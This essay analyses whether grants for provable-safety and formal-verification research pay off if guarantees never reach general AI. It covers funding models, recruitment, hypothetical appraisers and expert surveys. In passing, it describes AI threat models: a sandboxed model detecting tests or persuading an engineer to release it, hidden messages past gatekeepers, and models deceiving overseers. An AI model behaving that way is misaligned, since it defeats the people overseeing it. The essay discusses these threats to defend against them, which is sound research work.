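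Later events support Dalrymple's forecast that such AI would acquire the necessary skills anyway. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a general coding agent that surprised the expert guiding it by completing many complex proof steps. By October 2026, Claude had helped verify the open-source libraries.

When AI makes proofs cheaper, work on the remaining parts can become more valuable. Suppose a verified component needs £900,000 of proof work and £100,000 of specification work. A better specification tool that halves the specification cost saves £50,000, or 5 per cent of the total. If AI then cuts the proof cost to £50,000, the same tool reduces the total from £150,000 to £100,000, saving a third. A funder with £1 million could then pay for ten components with the tool, but only six without it.

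This assumes that somebody wants ten components. If only one water company would install any, finding more users would be worth more than either kind of tool. The advantage may also be temporary. AI already helps to write specifications, and if a grant funds a tool that takes four years to build, AI companies could leave little to do in that part of the field too before it is finished.

### Training better models by accident

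Tools for provable safety could also help companies build more capable AI. As Metz explains in *Cyber Defence*, an AI system can learn to write proofs by trial and error, and it needs problems to practise on. ARIA welcomes this use of its open-source toolkit. In its 2025 interview, Dalrymple said that leading AI companies were eager for hard tasks and that examples such as verifying a firewall "could be invaluable" to them. He called the arrangement a "win-win", because models better at proofs would make ARIA's tools more useful.

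A good argument for this view is that companies will train their models on something, and a proof checker is at least harder to cheat than a fixed set of tests. Companies also already have plenty of formal mathematics to train on, so ARIA's examples may add little to what their models can do.

A critic could reply that the same skills help attackers. The Anthropic experiment found bugs by attempting correctness proofs, and an attacker could do the same with software that nobody has fixed. Practice at long proofs might also improve a model's reasoning in areas unrelated to safety. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning grant because AI was advancing faster than expected, so it would be odd to spend the money on work that might speed it up further.

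A funder should apply the counterfactual rule equally to benefits and harms. If ARIA's tasks are invaluable to AI companies, they probably speed up AI progress meaningfully. If companies could easily replace them, the harm is small, but so is the benefit of training models on them. An advocate can't claim both a large benefit and negligible harm without evidence that the training improves verification much more than it improves other abilities.

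A funder could test this on a small scale by training two copies of an openly available model, one on the verification tasks and the other on the same amount of ordinary coding practice. Researchers would then compare the two models on new proofs, cyberattacks and general reasoning. The result might not hold for the largest models, but it would be better evidence than either side has now.

The choice of project also matters, because a large public benchmark gives models much more to train on than a tool that helps regulators read specifications. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* calls for more benchmarks because they would speed up the automation of specifications and proofs. The proposed collection of correct and wrong specifications would have the same effect if anyone could download all of it. Keeping most of it private would reduce its value for training and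 make it harder for companies to train their tools to pass the test.

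## Recruiting formal methods and programming-language researchers

A shared collection of correct and wrong specifications would need people who can write both, and few AI safety researchers have that training. Advocates of provable safety hope their field will also attract experts whom interpretability or governance would not, and that these experts will still be useful if guarantees never reach general AI. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which set out the case for its programme, found that fewer than 0.4 per cent of papers at top AI conferences mentioned proof or similar methods. That count predates the recent boom in AI-written proofs, but it suggests that the formal methods and AI communities barely overlapped.

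### How many people there are to recruit

The Federated Logic Conference, which brings ten conferences together every four years, drew over 2,100 people to Lisbon in July 2026, according to INESC-ID's *FLoC 2026* (2026). Alur's *A message regarding FLoC and SIGLOG* (2026) lists the ten conferences. They include the main meetings on computer-aided verification and theorem proving, but also meetings on constraint programming and knowledge representation, whose researchers may never have verified a program. Blazy's *Report on POPL 2026* (2026) gives about 700 attendees for a leading conference on programming languages. ICFP (2025), a conference on functional programming, lists 297 contributors.

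If half the attendees at the Lisbon conference work on verification or something close to it, adding the other two conferences gives 2,047 people. If 30 per cent of those are duplicates, about 1,400 remain. Many researchers skip these conferences in any given year, so the pool could be three times as large, or about 4,300. The half, the 30 per cent and the factor of three are all guesses.

If 3 per cent of the pool would seriously consider AI safety, that is about 40 to 130 people. Guaranteed safe AI has an estimated 10 to 100 full-time staff, so recruiting even half of them could change the field greatly. But a recruiter with a large budget would soon run out of candidates.

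### Skills that last and skills that don't

Specification will probably keep its value longest. In *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, Max Tegmark (2026) describes a division of labour in which people write the specifications and AI agents can write the proofs. Tegmark works on verification at the Beneficial AI Foundation, which is leading Signal Shot, an attempt to verify the code behind the messaging app Signal.

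One of the functions takes a very large number, stored in five parts, and must preserve its remainder when divided by a fixed prime. The specification requires the output to have the same remainder as the input, and it also limits the output's size. Without that limit, a function that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the specification. Someone who notices gaps like this in cryptography could also notice them in rules for AI agents.

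**Threat modelling** transfers too, but needs more adjustment. A cryptographer might assume that an attacker can read, delay or replace any message but can't guess a key. In an AI sandbox, the possible attacker is the program the company wants to run. It may detect when someone is testing it or persuade an engineer to let it out, and it changes with each version. A newcomer has to learn which of these dangers are realistic.

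**Compiler and systems work** is useful wherever AI needs trusted software around it. *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2026), an edition of a newsletter for people working on both subjects, describes muInference, a minimal program for running an AI model on the verified kernel seL4. muInference runs on an ordinary processor, so it doesn't need verified GPU drivers, but the problem of verifying them remains unsolved.

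**Proof engineering**, the work of writing and maintaining large proofs, is losing value fastest. *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a benchmark based on real changes to Lean's mathematics library. Language models did well on small edits but much worse on complex proof engineering. Claude's proofs about 123 libraries a year later suggest this gap is closing, though Signal Shot still relies on people to check that proofs are readable and easy to maintain.

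Recruits also have to learn machine learning practice, including how to train a model, design a fair test and reason from error rates. Verification researchers normally want to rule out every failure, but an oversight researcher may have to decide whether catching 95 per cent of harmful code is enough. Recruits who specify and model threats well should therefore remain useful if guarantees never reach general AI, but those who mainly write proofs would need to retrain.

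### The ways in

Apart Research and Atlas Computing organised two of the main programmes in 2026. Both programmes were about secure program synthesis, which means generating software together with evidence that it meets a specification. Apart Research runs AI safety hackathons and fellowships, and Atlas Computing promotes AI-powered verification tools.

| Route | People | Cost | What they did afterwards |
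|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's cybersecurity projects | 16 to 32, if all eight teams have two to four people | £22 million | Still at work |
| Signal Shot | 16 named outside collaborators | Not published | Still at work |
| Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship | 14 projects, number of fellows not published | Not published | No published follow-up found |
| Secure Program Synthesis Hackathon | No worldwide total found | Not published | Some published projects, no career follow-up found |
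| Paris workshop on verification in Lean | Not published | Not published | New collaborations, no career follow-up found |

ARIA pays for software rather than recruitment, and may spend much of its money on computing. Some team members will also have worked on verification already. The programme Ammann directs has a website where applicants can look for partners, which could help a verification researcher who knows nobody in AI.

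The Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship lasts four months and requires at least eight hours a week, or about 136 hours in total, which equals three and a half weeks of full-time work. That is enough time to build a prototype and for a mentor to judge whether a fellow would be a good hire, but not enough to learn a new field. According to *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship*, fellows are unpaid by default but can ask for a stipend. In the discussion of *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a commenter argued that obstacles can help select committed people, but conceded that family duties would stop some of them. Unpaid evening work probably deters many experienced engineers.

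The hackathon took place over a weekend in May, and the best teams could apply for the fellowship, according to Apart Research's *The Secure Program Synthesis Hackathon* (2026). An earlier Apart event on deception drew 189 participants and 21 final entries. *Finding Deception in Language Models* reports that several teams continued their projects afterwards.

Apart Research has published projects that probably came from the May event. In one, an AI attempted 50 verification tasks with advice from a second model. When the adviser was no more capable than the AI, nine tasks took fewer attempts and six took more, which could easily be chance. A stronger adviser helped the AI solve a task it otherwise always failed. This is a reasonable weekend experiment, but it doesn't show whether anyone changed careers.

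Atlas has also brought in people from neighbouring fields. Its head, Evan Miyazono, earned a doctorate in applied physics and then led research at the technology company Protocol Labs (Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono*). Its chief technology officer, Daniel Windham, worked on programming environments and on a DARPA system for connecting other systems (Schmidt Sciences' *Daniel Windham*). Schmidt Sciences supports their work on a tool for writing and checking specifications.

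A single placement in government could matter more than a whole fellowship, because a programme manager at DARPA can shape a programme as large as HACMS. Miyazono (2025) asked for candidates for this role in *FYIs*, a message to a mailing list on guaranteed safe AI.

University groups supply many of the people for these projects. Three of Signal Shot's 16 collaborators belong to one research group at the National University of Singapore. *There is no systematic pipeline for graduate level formal* claims that no programme trains graduate students from scratch to turn advanced mathematics into machine-checked proofs. That may be right, but the claim rests partly on the author's experience at one university. Students can at least take short courses in related skills, such as the two summer schools at the Lisbon conference.

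### Hire, retrain or borrow

A recruiter could hire verification researchers to apply their existing skills to software that protects AI, such as the storage for a model's weights. They would be productive almost immediately. Agustín Martínez Suñé followed roughly this path, from researching formal verification and machine learning at Oxford to his current work with Ammann on Safeguarded AI. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* lists a benchmark he co-wrote for testing such methods on AI agents. The main argument against hiring these researchers is that AI and cloud companies may pay for much of this work anyway.

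Retraining for interpretability or oversight opens up more jobs, because those fields employ several times as many people. It suits a verification researcher who wants to understand the models themselves. *Provably safe AI*, a research stream in the MATS AI safety training programme, makes the transition easier by applying formal specifications to explanations of neural networks. Its researchers study how far they can compress an explanation and still check that it matches the network. But a senior verification researcher who retrains gives up a rare skill to compete with younger people who know machine learning better.

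Anthropic's safety fellowship offers a broader comparison. More than 200 people have been through it since early 2025, and over 65 per cent have published work from it. That is a good result for a training programme, but Anthropic chose the fellows carefully, and those who publish may not stay in the field.

Part-time collaboration is probably the best starting point for established researchers. Signal Shot's collaborators come from places such as Stanford, Google and Microsoft, and can contribute without giving up their posts, so they lose only some time if the project fails. But a busy professor may contribute only a talk and a few emails. A funder could address this by paying for a fixed day a week, then offering a full-time post to anyone who does useful work on an AI problem.

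### Who would have come anyway

Signal Shot is good evidence that verification researchers will work with a safety organisation, but weaker evidence that they have joined AI safety, since Signal is a messaging app. *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes opportunities for using AI-assisted proofs to verify cryptography. Those opportunities are reason enough for a cryptographer to take part, whatever they think about AI risk.

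The promise of guarantees may even put some people off. A 2025 edition of the newsletter, *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*, announced that the newsletter had dropped "guaranteed safe AI" from its name, partly because the idea was "very scifi". It described fairly easy, uncontroversial work that nobody would do by default as more promising. The next edition imagined formal methods readers wondering who all the "AI existential safety wackos" were. These are one insider's impressions, but they suggest that a concrete security problem attracts formal methods researchers better than a plan to control superintelligence.

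Other safety work can also attract verification researchers. Ramana Kumar of Sequent, for example, used to do such work at Google DeepMind. People also move from AI safety into verification. Lummis (2026), in *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, introduces a speaker on verification benchmarks as an AI safety researcher. A programme that counted that speaker as a newcomer to AI safety would overstate its results.

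People who considered moving and declined rarely publish their reasons, so the available accounts make recruitment look easier than it is.

Companies now compete with philanthropists for these researchers. *Apr-May 2026 AI Security via Formal Methods* (2026) reported three new verification start-ups, one of which was hiring. A philanthropist who outbids a start-up changes what a verifier works on but doesn't add to the number of verifiers. That can still be worthwhile if better tools won't reach AI security by default, which is the newsletter's working assumption. Recruits may also leave later. In *AI security via formal methods*, Quinn worries about helping people use safety fellowships to start a career and then "just go into a frontier company anyway". Some of them may do safety work there, so a funder should ask what job they took as well as who employs them.

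Recruiting an expert into AI safety also takes them away from their current work. At ACM SecDev (2026), Rod Chapman described how Amazon verifies post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by quantum computers. If an engineer left such work for AI safety, proofs of code that protects many people might take longer. Employing experts part-time and training students disrupt this work less than hiring away the few people who can do it.

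### What a lasting recruit costs

A lasting recruit, for this purpose, is someone who meets two conditions two years after a programme. They do safety work that is useful even if guarantees never reach general AI, and they wouldn't be doing it without the programme. If a programme costs C and has n participants, the cost per lasting recruit is

$$\frac{C}{n \times s \times a}$$

Here s is the share of participants doing such work after two years, and a is the share of that group who wouldn't have taken it up otherwise. Nobody has published s or a for these programmes, so every input in the table is an assumption. The table describes a hypothetical part-time fellowship with 14 teams of three, costing $10,000 per fellow for staff, computing and travel.

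| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost for 42 fellows | $420,000 | $420,000 | $420,000 |
| Doing useful safety work after two years | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Of those, would not have come anyway | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Lasting recruits | 0.4 | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| Cost per lasting recruit | $1.1 million | $200,000 | $71,000 |

The highest cost is about 16 times the lowest, even though the total cost and the number of fellows are the same throughout. If the work recruits give up is worth a third as much as their new work, each recruit adds only two-thirds of the apparent benefit, and the middle cost rises to $300,000.

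Suppose a funder instead pays ten verifiers $150,000 each to retrain for a year. If half stay and half of those wouldn't have come anyway, the programme gains 2.5 lasting recruits at $600,000 each. That looks much worse than the fellowship, but the ten verifiers also do ten person-years of training and research, while the 42 fellows, at 136 hours each, would do only about three. A funder who values that research should subtract its worth from the cost before comparing the two programmes.

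Apart and Atlas could narrow the range cheaply by contacting their 2026 applicants in 2028, including those they narrowly rejected. If the rejected applicants were as likely as the fellows to be working on AI safety, the fellowship probably recruited hardly anyone to the field, however good its projects were.

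## Estimating the value of a grant, and why rankings differ

Retraining those ten verifiers would use only $1.5 million of a $10 million grant. Suppose a funder instead spends all $10 million on software and specifications. The earlier formula gives a rough idea of the grant's value if guarantees never reach general AI, and of which assumptions matter most. All inputs below are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

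### One grant, three appraisers

The money pays for three projects. One team verifies software that keeps customers' work separate on the servers that run AI models. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes Keystone, a real, ARIA-funded project of this kind involving researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. A second team builds verified safety limits for water and power companies, like the limiter on the chlorine pump. The third assembles the collection of correct and subtly wrong specifications for testing AI tools.

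Three imaginary appraisers assess the grant:

- Asha expects transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, within about three years. She mainly fears that people will lose control of it.
- Ben expects it in about a decade and mainly fears misuse, especially cyberattacks.
- Carla thinks AI companies won't adopt verified tools, however long they have.

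Many others share Ben's view. In IST's 2026 survey of national security practitioners, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 72 per cent put adversarial misuse among the top three threats to the United States. Carla's view also has support. *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by FAR.AI, argues that companies have too little incentive to invest in safety because it is expensive and a common good.

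The three agree on how likely each project is to deliver something useful under each kind of failure. "Technical limits" combines failures of world models, specifications and proofs. They also agree on the counterfactual shares, which are lowest for the servers because ARIA and cloud companies already pay for similar work.

| Project | If tools come too late | If AI companies don't adopt them | If technical limits stop them | Counterfactual share |
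|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server isolation | 30% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Safety limits for utilities | 30% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Specification tests | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

The appraisers disagree about which failure to expect and what each result would be worth. Each value is the most an appraiser would pay for that result.

| Input | Asha | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of each failure (late, not adopted, technical) | 70%, 10%, 20% | 20%, 20%, 60% | 10%, 70%, 20% |
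| Value of server isolation | $60 million | $25 million | $40 million |
| Value of safety limits | $10 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| Value of specification tests | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Harm, such as speeding up AI progress | $3 million | $1 million | $1 million |

For Asha, the chance that the team delivers server isolation is

$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.34$$

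Multiplying this by its value of $60 million and its counterfactual share of 0.3 gives $6.1 million. The same steps give the rest of the table. Each appraiser also estimated what $10 million would achieve in the best rival field.

| Result, in millions of dollars | Asha | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server isolation | 6.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Safety limits | 2.2 | 17.3 | 13.2 |
| Specification tests | 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
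| Harm | −3.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| **Total** | **9.8** | **25.0** | **19.9** |
| Best rival | 15 (oversight) | 18 (governance) | 14 (governance) |

Asha would turn the grant down even if nothing else were competing for the money, because she values it at slightly less than it costs. Ben and Carla would both fund it. Carla's doubts about AI companies barely affect her estimate of the grant's total value, since most of that value comes from utilities.

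### The input that reverses each ranking

**Asha** would change her mind if server isolation could arrive early. She gives it a 30 per cent chance of being useful in the future where tools come too late. If that chance rose above 71 per cent, she would value the grant more than oversight. A small component due in a year might reach that threshold, but a four-year project wouldn't.

**Ben's** ranking depends on utilities not getting the safety limits anyway. He would prefer governance if their counterfactual share fell from 60 per cent to below 36, which could easily happen if AI companies or start-ups began verifying industrial controllers as well as popular libraries. Halving his $60 million valuation would also reverse his ranking, and estimates of this kind can be wrong by far more than a factor of two.

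**Carla** counts all the damage that the safety limits would prevent, including damage from attackers who don't use AI. If she counted only the reduction in AI risk, and this was worth $10 million, she would choose governance, provided nearly all of governance's value to her came from reducing AI risk.

These totals leave out any chance of full scaling. If Asha thought full scaling would make this one grant worth $1 billion, a probability of full scaling just over 0.5 per cent would be enough to rank the grant above oversight. Nobody can tell a probability of 0.5 per cent from 0.1 per cent in a case like this, so an appraiser who includes full scaling can get almost any answer. That is a good reason to calculate the residual value separately.

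### When the rivals fall short too

The comparison so far assumes that provable safety research fails at its main aim, while its rivals might still succeed completely. A fairer comparison would also include the value of what the rivals would still produce if they missed theirs.

**Interpretability** might never explain whole models, and researchers at Google DeepMind have already adjusted to that possibility. In March 2025 they reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into recognisable concepts. In one test, a much simpler probe was better at detecting harmful requests, so the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. That December, Neel Nanda and his DeepMind colleagues announced a "pragmatic" approach of starting from concrete safety problems and measuring progress on test tasks, instead of trying to reverse-engineer networks completely.

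DeepMind's change resembles ARIA's move from gatekeepers to cybersecurity. In both cases insiders kept many of their methods and chose a nearer target. DeepMind had better evidence because it had tried the tool on a practical task, whereas ARIA cancelled its machine-learning grant before any work began. An interpretability team at an AI company also has possible users in the same company, while the developers of a verified firewall still have to find a water company willing to use it. But a probe detects only what its makers trained it to detect, so it can't establish that a model has no hidden aims.

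**Oversight** might fail once AI systems do work that people can't judge even with help. It would still be useful for weaker systems, including the coding agents that companies already use. If nobody notices when it stops working, reviewers could go on approving work they no longer understand.

**Governance** work might never lead to binding rules, but it would still leave voluntary standards, draft laws that a government could adopt after an accident, and officials who understand AI. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds, and found limited optimism about their feasibility.

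Here is how Asha might value $10 million in each field, again with invented numbers:

| Field | Chance of reaching its main aim | Value if it does | Value if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 20% | $27 million | $12 million | $15 million |
| Interpretability | 10% | $40 million | $8 million | $11.2 million |
| Provable safety | 0%, by assumption | Not counted | $9.8 million | $9.8 million |
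| Governance | 5% | $80 million | $4 million | $7.8 million |

On averages, provable safety comes third. If every field misses its main aim, it comes second, behind oversight.

The same question matters for Carla. Suppose her $14 million estimate for governance combines a 20 per cent chance of binding rules, which would make it worth $30 million, with an 80 per cent chance of no binding rules, which would make it worth $10 million. If she counts only AI risk and assumes there will be no binding rules, she values governance and provable safety at about $10 million each.

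### Paying for a different future

A funder might support provable safety even though its average return is lower, because it could pay off when other methods fail. Suppose that in one future, trained models are mostly honest with the people overseeing them, and in another, some models deceive them. The futures are equally likely. Each $10 million buys this much protection:

| | Honest models | Deceptive models | Average |
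|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| Provable safety | 4 | 14 | 9 |

If every unit of protection were equally valuable, all the money should go to oversight. But the first safeguards probably matter more than later ones. To represent this, let the benefit grow with the square root of protection, so that four times the protection is only twice as good. A funder with $20 million then gets

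$$\text{all oversight: } \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{40} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{4} \approx 4.16$$

$$\text{half each: } \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{24} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{16} \approx 4.45$$

Splitting the money is better, although average protection falls from 22 to 20.

Now suppose the second future is one where dangerous AI arrives in 18 months, before either field is ready. Oversight still provides 2 units there, but provable safety provides only 1. To keep its average at 9, let it provide 17 in the first future. The split is now worth

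$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{37} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{3} \approx 3.91$$

That is worse than putting everything into oversight. Provable safety has the same average return as before, but it now fails when oversight fails.

A small funder should apply this reasoning to the whole field's spending. Suppose others have already put $200 million into oversight, and that this provides 400 units of protection if models are honest and 40 if they are deceptive. With the figures in the original table, an extra $10 million would do almost twice as much good in provable safety as in oversight. The rest of the field already provides the diversification, so the small funder should put all its money into provable safety.

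The independence of the failures is open to dispute. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, someone who works on guaranteed safe AI described it as a source of layers in a "swiss cheese" defence, another name for defence in depth. This commenter thought the important questions were how quickly each kind of research can supply layers and how uncorrelated those layers are. Another commenter took Ammann to mean that guaranteed safe AI isn't a swiss cheese defence by itself, and pointed out that the portfolio of safety methods could still be one.

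A proof about a sandbox doesn't depend on the model's honesty, which is an advantage over most oversight. But very short timelines would hurt almost every kind of research, and a company that refuses to slow down for a verified gateway may also refuse to wait for human reviewers. Diversification is therefore a good argument for provable safety if the main worry is deception, but a poor one for Asha if the main worry is that the research will come too late.

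### What the advocates are assuming

Ammann is closest to Ben. She argues that what we know now justifies serious investment in the research, without claiming that it will definitely work. The research targets a limited range of AI systems, those too dangerous for people to deal with directly but not capable of discovering and exploiting new physics. She also sees a benefit that Ben's estimate leaves out, which is that a proof could let companies or countries that don't trust each other check that an agreement has been kept without seeing all the underlying details. That might make governance more valuable too, since a rule is easier to agree on if people can check compliance.

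Dalrymple's change of plan at ARIA can be described as a change in two inputs to the estimate. Shorter timelines made it more likely that the tools would come too late, and better general-purpose AI meant that more of the benefit of training a specialised one would have come anyway.

Tegmark gives most weight to the possibility that guarantees will scale all the way to general AI. In a December 2023 talk, he said that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, so his plan also needs governance to succeed. He described a small demonstration in which a neural network learned to add binary numbers. Software then extracted the network's method as a Python program, which the researchers proved correct for all numbers, including ones the network had never seen.

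Two years later, Tegmark proposed using the most powerful networks to write verified software instead of deploying the networks themselves. He conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge this way. If so, the most dangerous systems might be the easiest to replace. Binary addition is weak evidence for the conjecture, because people already know how to write a program that adds. Even if the conjecture is false, the method could still produce verified components.

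Omohundro's case depends on competing approaches being worth very little. In a reply to critics, he repeats the argument from his paper with Tegmark that powerful AI will probably exploit any system without a proof of safety. An appraiser who agreed would put the value of oversight and interpretability against advanced AI near zero, but would have to lower the value of the fallback too.

For Bengio, by contrast, most of Scientist AI's value presumably depends on full success, with a smaller scientific tool as the fallback, because he thinks a guardrail must be about as large as the leading models.

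### Objections and replies

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) gives three reasons for scepticism. He works on a closely related method as the maintainer of Hypothesis, a tool that randomly tests whether Python programs have stated properties. He estimates that a million developers use it.

His first objection is that large models are far too big for verification tools to analyse. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that guaranteed safe AI doesn't try to verify them. Omohundro makes the same point about gatekeepers. That answers the objection for this grant, because none of its three projects requires a proof about a neural network.

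Hatfield-Dodds also says that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. His example is a proposal to prove that synthetic DNA is safe for humans, which he thinks would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, working out directly what could go wrong and why.

Ammann replies that some useful questions are much narrower. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let it in. Because the model is cautious, this check would also reject some helpful gene therapies. She admits that current science can't do it yet. She adds that every safety plan relies on assumptions about the world, and hers at least makes them explicit. The objection is strong against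 ambitious world models, but it matters much less for a chlorine limit, which needs only a safe maximum and a minimum.

His last objection is that people won't be satisfied with verified software, because machine learning will outperform it at many tasks. Anyone can also turn a passive AI tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Omohundro replies that the surrounding infrastructure therefore needs proofs that an agent can't misuse it. This works only if the owners of that infrastructure adopt them, so Carla's doubts about adoption apply here too.

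A gatekeeper that stops hidden messages could be restrictive. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can choose only whether to give it. Few business tasks have a single right answer. She would also accept a limit on how much choice the AI has, but a company could still lose a lot of useful work.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, apparently Hatfield-Dodds (a reply calls him Zac), dismissed the programme as "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the paper was less than a year old and ARIA and others were funding projects that would test the idea. ARIA has since dropped its plan to demonstrate a gatekeeper, so the criticism still applies to the original programme, but not to verified software, which has been in use for years.

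Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it in the field's portfolio. He broadly favours using AI to produce verified tools, as long as nobody treats this as a substitute for work on AI safety. In terms of the formula, he gives full scaling a very low probability and may well accept a positive residual value. Ben could agree with nearly everything in Hatfield-Dodds's talk and still make the grant.

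Dickson's criticisms have a similar effect. Ammann quotes Dickson's argument that guarantees about the physical world would at best cover short periods. She replies that short guarantees can be enough if the system has a simpler backup controller. The proof then only has to show that the backup could still recover after the AI's next couple of steps, and the AI hands over control before recovery becomes impossible. This could work for a pump or a power grid, where engineers know what a safe state looks like. It is much harder to see what the backup would be once an AI has sent a persuasive message.

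Dickson also warns that if only superintelligent AI can write good enough models and specifications, its help will come too late. Ammann is more hopeful about AI assistants, and progress since then supports that view for proofs, but less clearly for models and specifications, which people still have to check. The warning is therefore more serious for full scaling than for the three projects in this grant, because their specifications are fairly simple.

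### Surveys and funders

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy surveyed researchers about a grant of the same size (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025, *Expert Survey*). It invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical research, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. For each area, they scored two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The ranking multiplies each area's two average scores.

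| Research area | Rank out of 76 | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 23 | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Debate between AI systems | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
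| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 |
| Interpretability foundations | 55 | 3.38 | 3.43 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 |

On these scores, the experts mildly agreed that formal verification was important and were neutral about what $10 million would achieve. This is evidence against the grant, but not very strong evidence, because only 11 people rated formal verification and the survey ended before much of the recent progress in AI-written proofs. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional, and the survey's top-ranked area had only three ratings for importance.

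Raters disagreed more about verifiable architectures than about any other area. The variance of the tractability scores was almost 3, which is very high on a five-point scale and means that many of the 12 raters gave scores near one end or the other. The average of 3.33 doesn't show this split, just as an average of 3 wouldn't show that Asha had given a 1 and Ben a 5, each for good reasons.

The practical parts of a field also tended to rank well above the ambitious parts. Applying interpretability methods came 13th, while analysing a network's features and circuits, which is closer to explaining the whole model, came 60th. Monitoring agents came 4th, while AI debate, a proposal for judging work beyond human ability, came 32nd. Formal verification of AI systems is also an ambitious goal. The survey left out governance. It also left out verified controllers at utilities, so it doesn't show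 how most of Ben's grant would have ranked.

Provable safety research did better when the question was narrower. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts. Formal verification of security properties, such as preventing a model from copying itself out of a data centre without permission, ranked ninth for importance. It wasn't among the six most cost-effective areas, which included incident response plans and standards for red-teaming. The paper discloses that one author co-founded a start-up whose products are closely aligned with that recommendation, though the participants decided the rankings and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias.

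Funders' choices also vary with how ambitious and how specific the work is. Open Philanthropy left formal verification off its 2025 list of technical priorities, but later, under its new name, made its largest AI safety grant to Resolution, which seeks mathematical guarantees about training. ARIA gave up on gatekeepers but still funds verified software. Neither funder published a comparison of residual values with these decisions, so the decisions are better evidence of what funders believe than of whether those beliefs are right.

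### Disagreements about facts and about purpose

Many of the appraisers' differences are about facts, such as timelines, the cost of a verified controller, how many utilities would install one, and the chance that somebody else would build it. Evidence could reduce the uncertainty about each of these. But no experiment will settle whether to count protection against ordinary cyberattacks, because that depends on what the grant is for.

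Asha estimates that the grant is worth $9.8 million. If she used Ben's probabilities for each kind of failure but her own values for the results, her estimate would rise to $13.2 million. If she used his values and her own probabilities, it would rise to $17.4 million. Most of the gap between their estimates therefore comes from what they think the results are worth, which looks like a difference of purpose.

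It may be partly factual, though. Asha values the safety limits at only $10 million, perhaps because she doesn't count a blackout as an AI safety problem, or because she thinks a hardened grid would do little to stop an AI that nobody controls. Ammann disputes the second reason, arguing that securing infrastructure would reduce the havoc that people or rogue AI could cause and help society stay stable enough to make good decisions about AI. If Ammann is right, Asha should value the safety limits more, even if her purpose stays the same.

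The commenters who argued over whether software security was "an AI safety agenda" had the same difficulty. One conceded that security wasn't a direct safety agenda but said it would help with AI control, which relies on software that a hostile model can't break. A red team could test this causal claim by giving an AI agent the same task in a verified sandbox and in an ordinary one.
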